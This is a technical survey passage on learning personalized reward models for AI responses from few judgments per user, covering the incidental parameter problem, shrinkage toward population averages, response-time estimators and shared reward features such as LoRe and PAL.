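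A larger test used the language model Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on a public dataset relabeled with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Using unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, the simulation redrew the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of discarding data. It also doesn't test the variance correction.

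Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward for each type, averaging these rewards, and relabeling the data with the average. This uses every judgment, but it works only if the developer knows the types and can estimate their rewards well. If each type is a single user with five judgments, the estimates have the same errors as any individual reward fitted to so little data.

### How much detail T judgments reveal

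Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1956 that the incidental parameter problem can disappear if the user-specific parameters are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The analyst fits the shared parameter and the distribution together by maximum likelihood, without assuming the distribution's shape. Under their conditions, both estimates converge to the true values as N grows with T fixed. One condition is that no two combinations of shared parameter and distribution produce the same data. One judgment per user does not meet this condition, as the example with b = 1 and b = 2 shows. Two judgments per user at different values of x are enough to determine b, because conditional likelihood can estimate it whatever the distribution of tastes.

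The distribution itself is harder to learn. If all the pairs are equal in quality, each user's judgments reduce to a count between 0 and T, and the data consist of the shares of users with each count. These shares determine only the averages of p_u, p_u² and so on up to the T-th power. Suppose that in one population, half of users pick the longer response 25% of the time and half pick it 75% of the time. In another, three quarters pick it half the time, an eighth always pick it and an eighth never do. With two or three judgments per user, both populations produce the same expected share of users with each count. With four, the expected share who pick the longer response every time is 16.0% in the first and 17.2% in the second, so detecting the difference takes a large N.

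Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied how close the fitted distribution of p_u gets to the truth. They measured the error as the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A histogram of each user's share of longer choices has an error of order 1/√T, however many users there are. Maximum likelihood over all possible distributions reduces this to order 1/T when T is small compared with the logarithm of N. If everyone is indifferent and T = 5, the histogram is off by 0.19 on average, while the maximum likelihood distribution converges to the truth as N grows.

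No method can do much better in the worst case. Vinayak and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Tian, Kong and Valiant that, for any estimator and any number of users, some distribution gives an expected error above 1/(4T), where T is the number of judgments per user. This bound is 0.25 for one judgment, 0.125 for two and 0.05 for five. An error of 0.05 in a choice probability can mean a large error in taste, since moving from 0.93 to 0.98 raises a_u from 2.6 to 3.9.

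This is why the average taste can remain unknown even when the distribution of choice probabilities looks accurate. Taste is the log-odds of p_u, which no finite combination of powers of p_u can reproduce exactly. Aiyer and Shao show that for any fixed number T of repeated judgments, two populations can produce identical data even though their average tastes have opposite signs. If tastes have a known bound, however, the difference between those averages shrinks exponentially as T grows. Ranking two options whose average rewards differ by Δ therefore requires a number of repeated judgments proportional to log(1/Δ).

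One of their estimators replaces log(k/(T − k)) with H(k) − H(T − k), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. This is always finite. Averaged over users with choice probability p, it equals the first T terms of an infinite series for the log-odds:

(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …, with q = 1 − p.

In the population with tastes of 1 and −3, this estimator averages 0.05 at T = 1, 0.08 at T = 2 and 0.05 at T = 5, all with the wrong sign. Its average first turns negative at T = 8. A randomized version asks most people only once or twice and a few people many times, with an average of between 1 and 2.24 judgments per person in simulations. All of this assumes that repeated judgments of the same pair are independent, but people who see a pair again may remember their first answer.

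If pairs can vary in every direction, two judgments per person are enough in principle to identify the entire distribution of weight vectors, under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues. This may take very many people, though. With eight features, their upper bound on the number needed to learn how lopsided the distribution is includes a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. The true requirement may be far smaller.

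### Assuming that tastes are symmetric

If tastes vary symmetrically around their average, a majority vote reveals which response has the higher average reward. When two responses have the same average reward, every person who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, so the vote splits 50:50. Raising everyone's reward for one response then gives it a majority. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use this fact to build an estimator that needs only one anonymous judgment per person. It selects the reward whose rankings agree with the most judgments. Standard fitting instead tries to match the choice probabilities, and it remains biased even when tastes are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, standard fitting gives less weight to people with stronger tastes, whose choices are more predictable.

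The sign estimator recovers the direction of the average weight vector, which is enough to rank responses, but not its length. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of judgments, so halving the error takes eight times as many judgments. Computing the exact optimum can be infeasible, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people. For each one, GPT-4o-mini received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The angle between the estimated and true average weight vectors fell from 63° with standard fitting to 41° with the sign estimator, and disagreement with the average reward fell from 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. These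 results are encouraging because the simulated tastes weren't forced to be symmetric. Still, 41° is a large error, and a language model's guesses may vary less, or more symmetrically, than real people's choices.

The population with tastes of 1 and −3 is not symmetric, and the sign estimator would follow its 53% majority and choose the longer response. One judgment per person on a single pair is not enough to detect the asymmetry, because a symmetric population could have produced the same 53%.

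### Using how long people take to choose

People tend to choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to measure strength of preference from a single anonymous choice. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold h in favor of one option or −h in favor of the other. The evidence drifts at a rate v equal to the difference between the person's rewards for the two options. The probability of choosing the first option is logistic(2hv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model.

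With h = 0.5, v equals the taste a_u for an equal-quality pair. In the population where everyone has a taste of 0.10, choices of the longer and shorter responses take equally long on average. In the population with tastes of 1 and −3, choices of the shorter response are about 20% faster, because most of them come from the minority with strong tastes. Response times therefore distinguish two populations that looked identical when each person's choice was the only data.

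The estimator converts each response time into a number, makes it positive or negative according to the choice, and averages the results. Echenique and colleagues prove that, if h is known, this average is an unbiased estimate of the mean reward difference whatever the distribution of tastes. If h is unknown but the same for everyone, they estimate it from the fastest responses, which depend mainly on how much evidence must accumulate before a choice. The combined estimate converges to the true mean as the number of people grows, even if each person makes only one choice. A version for weighted features also requires that people's tastes be unrelated to the pairs they see.

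In simulations, the error of the response-time method kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of the standard Bradley–Terry fit leveled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on data from 98 people choosing between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fit each person's roughly 140 choices separately and compared both methods with the average of those fits. At 5,000 pooled choices, the response-time estimate was within about 4° of this average, an improvement on the standard estimate, which already did well at within about 7°.

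Response times are harder to interpret when people judge AI responses, because much of the time goes to reading. Reading time varies with the person and the length of the text, and the basic model leaves it out. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for such delays. The assumption that everyone has the same threshold is a bigger worry. Someone who clicks quickly without much thought has a low threshold, and the estimator would overstate the strength of that person's preference. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet use them to check how much these problems matter.

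## What does shrinking toward the population gain, and whom does it cost?

If most people have only mild tastes for length, a user who picks the longer response five times in a row probably did so partly by chance. A developer who knows how tastes vary across the population can account for this by shrinking the user's estimate toward the population average. This lowers the average error across users, but it can make the estimates worse for people whose tastes really are unusual.

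### How far to move each estimate

Let μ be the average taste in the population and τ² the variance of tastes. Let â_u be the estimate from user u's own judgments, with sampling variance V. The shrunk estimate keeps a fraction w of the user's deviation from the average:

μ + w(â_u − μ).

Its error has two parts. It keeps a fraction w of the noise in â_u, and it misses a fraction 1 − w of the user's true deviation. Averaged over users, the squared error is

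w²V + (1 − w)²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = τ² / (τ² + V).

Suppose the taste variance is 0.5. For users who are close to indifferent and judge pairs of equal quality, V is about 4/T, so w = T/(T + 8). The population average therefore counts for as much as eight judgments. Shrinkage keeps about 38% of a user's estimated deviation at T = 5 and 71% at T = 20.

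The table compares typical errors, meaning the square root of the average squared error, for three ways of estimating a_u.

| Judgments (T) | Weight on the user's own deviation | Population average only | Own judgments only | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 56% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

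Shrinkage reduces mean squared error even though it biases every estimate whose true value differs from μ. At T = 5, it cuts the variance from 0.80 to 0.12 and adds an average squared bias of 0.19, for a mean squared error of 0.31.

The formula for the error does not include the number of users, N. With more users, a developer can estimate μ, τ² and b more accurately, but even with exact values, the typical error at T = 5 would still be 0.55. The shrunk estimate converges to the user's taste only as T grows and w approaches 1.

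In practice, μ and τ² have to be estimated from the same users' data, which makes the method empirical Bayes. With enough users, this adds little error. In a simulation with 1,394 raters, Raj found that estimating the variance raised the average squared error by only about 0.2% compared with knowing it.

A histogram of shrunk estimates would make users' tastes look more alike than they are, while unshrunk estimates exaggerate the differences. In the example, the true tastes have a standard deviation of 0.71. At T = 5, the unshrunk estimates have a standard deviation of 1.14, and the shrunk ones 0.44.

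### Combining choices with the population distribution

The simple weight assumes that â_u is finite and has normal errors, which fails with only five choices. A better method applies Bayes' rule to the choices directly. It multiplies the share of the population with each possible taste by the probability that someone with that taste would have made these choices, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The average of this distribution is the estimate of the user's taste. If tastes are normal with mean zero and variance 0.5, a user who picks the longer of two equally good responses all five times gets an estimate of 0.80. For the same choices, maximum likelihood gives infinity and Firth's penalty gives 2.40.

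Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, used this method to estimate individual customers' tastes. Mixed logit is the random-effects version of a logistic choice model. They first simulated 300 customers who chose among three options. Two of the four weights varied across customers, each with a mean and variance of 1. The estimator used the true population distribution.

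| Choices per customer | Average absolute error | Standard deviation of the estimates (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

These errors remain even when the population distribution is known perfectly, so adding customers could not remove them. Revelt and Train also warn against judging the method by how much the estimates vary across people. After one choice, the estimates vary 41% as much as the true weights do, but the error falls by only about 10%.

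Revelt and Train then studied 361 households that had each made 8 to 12 choices among hypothetical electricity suppliers. They held out each household's last choice, fitted the population distribution to the remaining choices, and used the household's earlier choices to predict the last one. The population distribution alone gave the option the household chose an average probability of 0.35, and adding the household's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The probability rose for 260 households, by 0.26 on average, and fell for the other 101, by 0.12 on average. They suggest several reasons for the declines: the last choice may have involved a trade-off that the earlier ones did not cover, the model left out features that mattered to only a few people, and some people choose erratically.

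In this study, estimates could still show minority tastes after shrinkage. The average household disliked long contracts, but one customer's estimate showed a clear preference for them.

### Why random effects protect the shared weight

Like Kiefer and Wolfowitz's method, a random-effects analysis can avoid the incidental parameter problem. It averages the probability of each user's whole sequence of choices over the population distribution instead of fitting a taste for each user. Each user then contributes one independent sequence, so the usual theory applies if the model is right and the judgments contain enough information to determine b, μ and τ².

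Averaging over tastes is different from fitting each one with a penalty on large deviations, although machine-learning papers sometimes call both methods mixed effects. Suppose b = 1, tastes are normal with mean zero and variance 0.5, and each user judges two pairs, one with x = 0.5 and one with x = −0.5. Averaging over tastes, as a random-effects analysis does, gives an estimate of b that converges to 1. Fitting b and all the tastes together gives an estimate that converges to 2 without a penalty, to 1.20 with a penalty ten times too weak, and to 0.92 with the penalty that matches the true taste variance. The penalty reduces the bias but does not remove it, even at the right strength.

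Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, use the penalized method to learn which images people like. They give each user 50 weights, the sum of a shared vector and a personal deviation, and fit the shared vector and all the deviations together. They tested the method on 631 people who had chosen between pairs of generated images, holding out 50 choices per person. Personal weights predicted the held-out choices 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points better than one set of weights for everyone, even for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. Without some form of shrinkage, 50 weights could fit so few choices perfectly.

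They also compared this joint fit with one that estimated each user separately. The joint fit was 1.1 points more accurate for users with roughly 20 to 30 pairs and 0.7 points more accurate for those with 30 to 60. It made no difference for users with the fewest pairs, where one would expect shrinkage to matter most. But both versions pulled users toward a shared vector, so the comparison shows the effect of fitting jointly, not of shrinking.

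### When the assumed distribution is wrong

A random-effects analysis must assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, but a wrong shape does not always bias b. If everyone judges the same two pairs, tastes cancel out among users who pick the longer response exactly once, as in conditional likelihood. Any assumed shape that can match the shares of users who pick the longer response zero, one and two times therefore gives the right b. With other sets of pairs, the assumed shape can affect b.

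Estimates for individuals depend more directly on the shape of the assumed distribution, because it determines how plausible an extreme taste is. Revelt and Train fitted their electricity data with normal, uniform and triangular distributions, and with a mixture of normal and lognormal ones. The average tastes were similar, but the shares of customers above or below a given level differed. The first three distributions also implied that a noticeable share of customers valued time-of-day pricing as though it cost less than its lowest price or more than its highest. The mixture ruled out positive tastes for time-of-day and seasonal rates, and it fitted best.

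They recommend checking the assumed shape by averaging the customers' individual distributions, which should match the population distribution if the model is right. When they allowed for uncertainty in the population estimates, the check showed a problem with the normal model. The average weight on time-of-day pricing moved from −8.3 to −9.2, close to the value in the best-fitting model. When they used only the point estimates, the check showed almost no problem, and they did not know why. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the shape is right.

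### When tastes go with prompts

A more serious problem arises when users' tastes are related to the pairs they judge, for instance because users who like long answers ask more open-ended questions. Let x̄_u be the average quality advantage of the longer response in user u's pairs, and suppose the user's taste for length, a_u, rises by 0.5 for each unit of x̄_u. Comparing one user's choices across pairs still gives the true weight on quality, b = 1. Comparing different users gives a weight of about 1.5, because those who see better long responses also like length more. The usual random-effects analysis combines both comparisons, so it can overestimate b no matter how many users there are.

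Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, proposed a remedy that lets the average taste depend on what the user sees:

a_u = μ + θ x̄_u + ν_u,

where ν_u is the part of the taste unrelated to the pairs. The probability of picking the longer response becomes logistic(μ + θ x̄_u + ν_u + b x). The analyst fits θ along with b, μ and the variance of ν_u. The new term absorbs the difference between users, which leaves b to describe how one user's choices change with quality. Chamberlain's more general version gives each of the user's T pairs its own coefficient instead of using only their average. Arellano (1993) follows both in treating the original bias as the result of leaving relevant variables out of a regression.

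An analyst can also test for the problem by checking whether θ differs from zero, as Stata's blog explains for linear models. In a linear model of ratings, adding x̄_u gives exactly the same b as fixed effects. This is one reason Mundlak objected to sharply distinguishing fixed from random effects, an objection Lee discusses in *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models*. With choices, the two estimates are no longer identical, and adding x̄_u works only if the model for ν_u is right. A developer who doubts that model can estimate b by conditional likelihood where possible, and use the taste distribution only for individual users.

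The remedy also changes the shrinkage target from μ to μ + θ x̄_u. The estimate for someone who asks many open-ended questions then starts from the average taste of people who ask similar questions. With several reward features, a developer would include the user's average difference on each, and perhaps the topics of their prompts.

None of this helps if users with different tastes never judge the same kinds of pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, simulated this case with two types of user, one judging responses by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. They varied how often users wrote prompts that matched their own objective, from half the time to always. They tested reward models on mismatched prompts, such as an ordinary request for help from a user who judges by harmlessness.

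Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested three models that were told each user's objective. When users had only written prompts that matched their objectives, all three models were right slightly less than 55% of the time on mismatched prompts. Accuracy improved when the training data contained more mismatched prompts. A model that learned shared features before applying the user's objective also did better than one that combined them from the start. The labels for mismatched prompts were synthetic, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real users. But the reason for the failure is general, since choices on one kind of prompt do not show what a user would want on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning some prompts at random.

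### What shrinkage gained on real ratings

Raj's method, PEBS, is the most detailed test of empirical Bayes shrinkage on feedback about AI responses, but it uses numerical ratings, not choices. A language model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences first gives each response a reward r. PEBS then models person j's rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, as

α_j r + β_j + noise.

The offset β_j shows how generous a person's ratings are, and the slope α_j shows how strongly those ratings respond to the reward. PEBS shrinks each person's fitted offset and slope toward the population average, using the weight derived above. The offsets had a standard deviation of 10.8 points, while single ratings scattered by about 23.5 points. The population average therefore counts about as much as 4.8 of a person's own ratings when PEBS estimates their offset.

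The test covered 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each. Raj repeatedly fitted the model to four-fifths of each person's ratings and predicted the rest.

| Method | Typical error, in points | Change from one fit for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with no calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
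| Separate fits, shrunk | 23.33 | −8.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 8.6% reduction runs from 7.6% to 9.4%. The reduction was 7.6% when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations. Most of the reduction came from using personal fits rather than from shrinking them, since many participants gave enough ratings for an unshrunk fit to work well.

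Shrinkage mattered more when ratings were scarce. Separate fits needed 20 ratings per person to match the population fit, a single fit for everyone, while shrunk fits beat it from five ratings onward. At three ratings, the shrunk fits did worse than the population fit. Shrinkage with the right weights could not do worse on average, so the weights were probably inaccurate with so little data. Raj recommends using the population fit until a person has given five ratings.

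In an ablation, shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they contained no information about the responses. Knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their next rating, but not which of two responses they will prefer, because the offset adds the same amount to both. The taste for length, a_u, instead adds only to the reward of the longer response.

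The slopes don't change the ranking either, as long as they are positive. The model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both with PEBS and with one fit for everyone. PEBS lowered the average Bradley–Terry loss, which also depends on the size of the reward difference, by 5.7%, though the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes this improvement to a minority of users with atypical offsets. But offsets cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula too, so the improvement must come from the slopes.

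PEBS also reduced the error by 9.7% on ratings of how harmful responses were, but only when it shrank both the offsets and the slopes. Shrinking either one alone increased the error. The result also depends on the reward model. In another test, which treated five aspects of quality as if they were five raters, PEBS more than doubled the error in coherence scores for two of four language models.

Raj also derived a formula that forecasts the benefit from a small pilot sample. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets, but on MultiPref, where people compare responses on a five-point scale, it predicted an 18.0% reduction and the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to the formula's assumption of normally distributed errors, which such data violate. MultiPref's comparisons are closer than 0–100 ratings to the judgments used to train most reward models, so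 the large gain on PRISM is weak evidence of what shrinkage would achieve with choices.

### A user who prefers short answers

In this example, the average taste for length in the population is 0.5, with variance 0.5 as before. About a quarter of users prefer shorter responses, and about 1 user in 60 prefers them at least as strongly as a user with a_u = −1. If b = 1, a user with a_u = −1 would give up one unit of quality for a shorter response. The table shows the results for such a user after five judgments between equally good responses.

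| Times the longer response wins | Chance for this user | Firth's estimate | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | −2.40 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 38% | −1.10 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 28% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.40 | 1.14 |

The shrunk estimates average −0.05, so on average the system would treat this user as almost indifferent to length. They have the wrong sign 41% of the time, compared with 12% for Firth's estimates. Even if the user picks the shorter response every time, the shrunk estimate is only about half as strong as the true taste.

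Shrinkage gives this user a typical error of 1.00, which is worse than the 0.91 from Firth's estimate but better than the 1.50 from the population average. In general, shrinkage is worse than a user's own estimate when the user's taste is more than √(2τ² + V) from the average. If tastes are normally distributed, this applies to about 6% of users at T = 5 and 12% at T = 20. Shrinkage is expected to do worse than the population average for users close to that average, because their own judgments mostly add noise. These users make up 46% of the population at T = 5.

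Raj reports that PEBS lowered the error for 71.9% of the PRISM participants and raised it for 28.1%, and links the losses to rare people who really are extreme. But Raj compared PEBS with a single fit for everyone, and by the calculation above, extreme raters should usually gain from moving partway from that fit toward their own data. Many of those who lost may instead be ordinary raters with a few unrepresentative ratings. Chance in the held-out ratings will also explain some of the losses.

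An experiment with simulated users shows more directly what unusual people can lose. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models play people with distinctive preferences, such as a magazine editor, and used each persona's choices to decide how to combine 16 to 29 specialized models into one. Their Bayesian method shrinks each persona's weights toward equal weights, a target they chose in advance instead of learning it from other users. With up to 100 choices, its weights varied less from sample to sample than maximum likelihood weights.

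The personas nevertheless tended to prefer the results of maximum likelihood. At 100 choices, they favored the Bayesian version in 28% of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports, 45% for image captions and 43% for stories. The Bayesian version beat equal weights in all three tasks, with 92%, 77% and 64%, respectively. The personas probably preferred maximum likelihood because equal weights are a poor starting guess for people designed to be different, so the bias outweighed the gain in stability.

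### Can shrinkage be fairer to unusual users?

The system can shrink each user's estimate toward the average of their group instead of the whole population. Suppose that 80% of users belong to a group with an average taste of 0.8 and 20% to a group with an average of −0.7, each with a variance of 0.14. The overall mean and variance are the same as before. If the system knows that the user with a_u = −1 belongs to the smaller group, the simple formula gives an average estimate of −0.74 after five judgments, compared with −0.08 when it shrinks toward the population average.

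But some users are unusual within their own group. Because tastes vary less within a group, the weight on a user's own deviation falls from 38% to 15%. A member of the smaller group with a_u = 0.5 would get an average estimate of −0.52. The system would treat this person as preferring short answers, largely because others in the group do.

Groups also help only if they predict taste. Revelt and Train point out that demographic characteristics can enter the population distribution directly. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) applies the same idea to online advertising, where the estimate for an item with little data draws on its parent group. But when Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English in PRISM, only gender was clearly related to either the slope or the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance in offsets. Groups based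 on behavior may work better. A rival method that sorts users by learned prototypes reduced the error by 8.1% when whole conversations were held out, compared with 5.9% for PEBS, although the two methods differ in other ways.

A developer can also keep one population but assume a distribution that allows for unusual people. A normal distribution pulls an estimate toward the average in proportion to its distance from it. Distributions with heavier tails, such as Student's t, pull less on distant estimates. Raj mentions this as a possible extension but did not test it. In the two-group population, a system given the true distribution but not each user's group would estimate −0.74 for a user who always picks the shorter response, compared with −0.48 under the normal assumption. But if the user picks the longer response twice, the estimate is 0.19, which still has the wrong sign. The user with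 a_u = −1 would therefore get the wrong sign as often as before, 41% of the time. The developer would also first have to learn the shape of the distribution, which is hard when each user gives only a few judgments.

Average accuracy can hide these drawbacks. Imai and colleagues found that language models trained on PRISM and Community Alignment fitted the preferences of underrepresented education groups less well than the overall average suggested. Their models did not estimate individual preferences, but shrinkage could worsen the problem if people in smaller groups also give fewer judgments, because it most strongly affects estimates for people with the least data. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when decisions depend on extreme cases.

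More judgments help every unusual user, regardless of the groups or the distribution. Under the simple formula, the shrunk estimate for the user with a_u = −1 averages −0.5 after 16 judgments and −0.8 after 52.

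## Do shared reward features solve the problem?

Besides shrinking a user's weights, a developer can reduce noise in the estimates by fitting fewer weights, as most recent methods for personalized rewards do. The developer learns K reward features from everyone's judgments, freezes them, and then fits only K weights for each new user. K is often a few dozen or less, while a language model represents each response by thousands of numbers, so sharing features greatly reduces the variance of a new user's estimate.

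This strategy has two weak points. The features are shared parameters, like b in the running example, and developers usually fit them together with all the users' weights, so if each user gives only T judgments, adding users may not correct the features. And if the features leave out something a user cares about, that user's reward stays wrong no matter how many judgments they give.

### Four methods and their limits on the weights

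In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start from an existing reward model that summarizes each response as 4,096 numbers. Multiplying these numbers by a matrix gives K basis rewards, and each user's reward is a weighted average of them. Bose and colleagues fit the matrix and all the weights together by maximum likelihood. They average the loss within each user first, so that people with many judgments do not dominate. For a new user, they keep the matrix fixed and fit only the weights. The loss has no penalty, but the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They choose K from a range of 2 to 50 by accuracy on held-out data.

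*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constrains the weights in the same way but uses K prototypes, which are like imaginary users. In one version, each prototype is a point that stands for an ideal response. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and a response gets a higher reward the closer it is to that point. All users share the prototypes and the distance measure.

Barreto and colleagues train the language model itself to output K features, and jointly learn the weights of the people who supplied the training judgments. The weights can take any value, and the loss doesn't penalize them. In the experiments, each new user's weights received only about 384 small updates, which probably kept them from growing very large.

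*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the sum of each user's squared weights, both when learning the features and when fitting a new user.

| Method | Limit on a user's weights | Effect after a few judgments |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe and PAL | At least 0, adding up to 1 | No infinite weights, but no pull toward the average |
| Reward features | None, apart from K and the number of training steps | Depends on when training stops |
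| Reward factorization | Penalty on squared weights | Pull toward zero |

The running example shows why the constraint in LoRe and PAL is a poor substitute for shrinkage. Suppose b is known and there are two basis rewards, one with a taste for length of −2 and the other with a taste of 2. Weighted averages of the two cover every taste in between. A user who picks the longer of two equally good responses four times out of five gets an estimate of 1.39, the same as under unrestricted maximum likelihood. A user who picks the longer response every time gets 2 instead of infinity. But a single judgment is enough to put the estimate at −2 or 2. With any number of basis rewards, the best fit to one judgment puts all the weight on whichever most favors the chosen response.

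The penalty in reward factorization shrinks a new user's weights toward zero, which has the same effect as assuming that weights are normally distributed around zero. Weights of zero give every response the same reward, so when a user has given few judgments, the penalty pulls their predicted preferences toward indifference rather than toward what most people like.

The penalty has less effect when the features are still being learned, because multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves the rewards unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. The penalty therefore shrinks the rewards only if something else, such as stopping training early, limits the size of the features. Shenfeld and colleagues added it mainly for stability. Without it, either the features or the weights tended to become very large, and results varied more between training runs.

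### Fitting a newcomer's weights

Barreto and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number of judgments a new user gives. In their simulation, each user liked or disliked each of 13 text properties, such as length or share of adverbs, and always chose the response that better matched those tastes. The researchers did not give the model these properties. It learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated raters and then adapted to 500 new users.

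| Judgments from the new user | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Accuracy was well above chance at 10 and 30 judgments, even though 32 weights can fit that many judgments perfectly. The model learned little from five judgments. These users chose without noise, so real users would probably need to give more judgments.

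A developer can get more out of each judgment by choosing the pairs carefully. Let d_t be the difference in features between the two responses in pair t, and p_t the fitted probability of the user's choosing the first. Shenfeld and colleagues calculate the matrix

H = Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t) d_t d_tᵀ + βI,

where β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. H measures how much the judgments so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights. The next pair is the one with the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, which means that it differs in the direction about which least is known. If a user has already judged several pairs that differ in length, the next pair might differ in formality. The system then generates two responses with that difference. In a test on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

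Shenfeld and colleagues also tried their method on 28 volunteers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalized version of it. They preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, since the features came entirely from simulated users. However, no volunteer saw responses tailored to somebody else or to the average person, so part of the gain may come from changes most people would have liked.

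### Can joint fitting distort the features?

A small example shows that it can. Suppose there is one learned feature, length + θ × bullet points, and each user has one weight w_u on it. The true θ is 1, so each user values a unit of bullet points as much as a unit of length. Each user judges two pairs of responses. The first pair differs only in length and the second only in bullet points, each by one unit. The user picks the longer response with probability logistic(w_u) and the one with more bullet points with probability logistic(θw_u).

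If a user picks both the longer response and the one with more bullet points, or neither, an infinite weight fits their choices perfectly for any positive θ. The estimate of θ therefore depends on the users who pick only one of the two. If θ is 1, the best weight for such a user is zero, and the fitted probability of their two choices is 1/4. If θ is close to zero, a large weight makes the choice about length nearly certain and leaves the choice about bullet points at about 1/2, which raises the probability of the pair to almost 1/2. A very large θ also allows almost 1/2, but with the choice about bullet points nearly certain and the choice about length at about 1/2.

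Maximum likelihood therefore drives θ to zero or infinity, whatever its true positive value and however many users there are, so the learned feature describes only length or only bullet points. More judgments per user eventually prevent this. If half the users have a weight of 1 and half −1, and each judges equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the extreme values of θ still fit better than the true value with four or six judgments per user, but worse with eight.

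This derivation applies to unpenalized maximum likelihood. Limits on the weights would change the bias, but the incidental-parameter results give no reason to think such limits would remove it.

Most published experiments could not have revealed such a bias, because they learned the features from raters who each gave many judgments. Barreto and colleagues used about 192,000 simulated judgments from 60 raters, or roughly 3,200 each. One dataset in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues has 100 judgments from each of 84 simulated users.

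LoRe's test on PRISM is much closer to the problem case. LoRe learned the features from 643 participants with an average of 3.84 judgments each, about 2,500 in total. Even with K = 2, the matrix that produces the basis rewards has 8,192 entries, so the shared part alone had more parameters than there were judgments. Bose and colleagues still report 71.0% accuracy for new participants, compared with 61.0% for a population reward. However, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) later measured only 63.1% for LoRe in *One Adapts to Any*.

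In a test on simulated users, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices after nine judgments each, compared with 86.4% for the population reward. Each user's true reward was a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The judgments were also easy to learn from, since each compared the responses the user would score highest and lowest.

### When a feature is missing

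Suppose a user cares equally about length and bullet points, but the only learned feature is length. If the two properties vary independently across pairs, with normally distributed differences of equal size, the best reward based on length alone agrees with the user's true reward on 75% of pairs. More judgments from this user would not raise that figure. Adding a feature for bullet points would remove the limit, but the developer would then have to estimate one more weight from the same few judgments.

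LoRe and PAL also do not allow negative weights. If every basis reward favors longer responses, no weighted average can favor shorter ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to people whose tastes fall outside the range its prototypes span, and suggest adding new prototypes over time.

The number of features is therefore a compromise. Shenfeld and colleagues tried different numbers, using 40 judgments from each new user, and found that accuracy improved little beyond six features. The prompts came from PRISM, but language models playing the participants made the judgments, and real people may differ in more ways. The study also measured average accuracy, which a feature that matters a great deal to 1% of users would barely affect.

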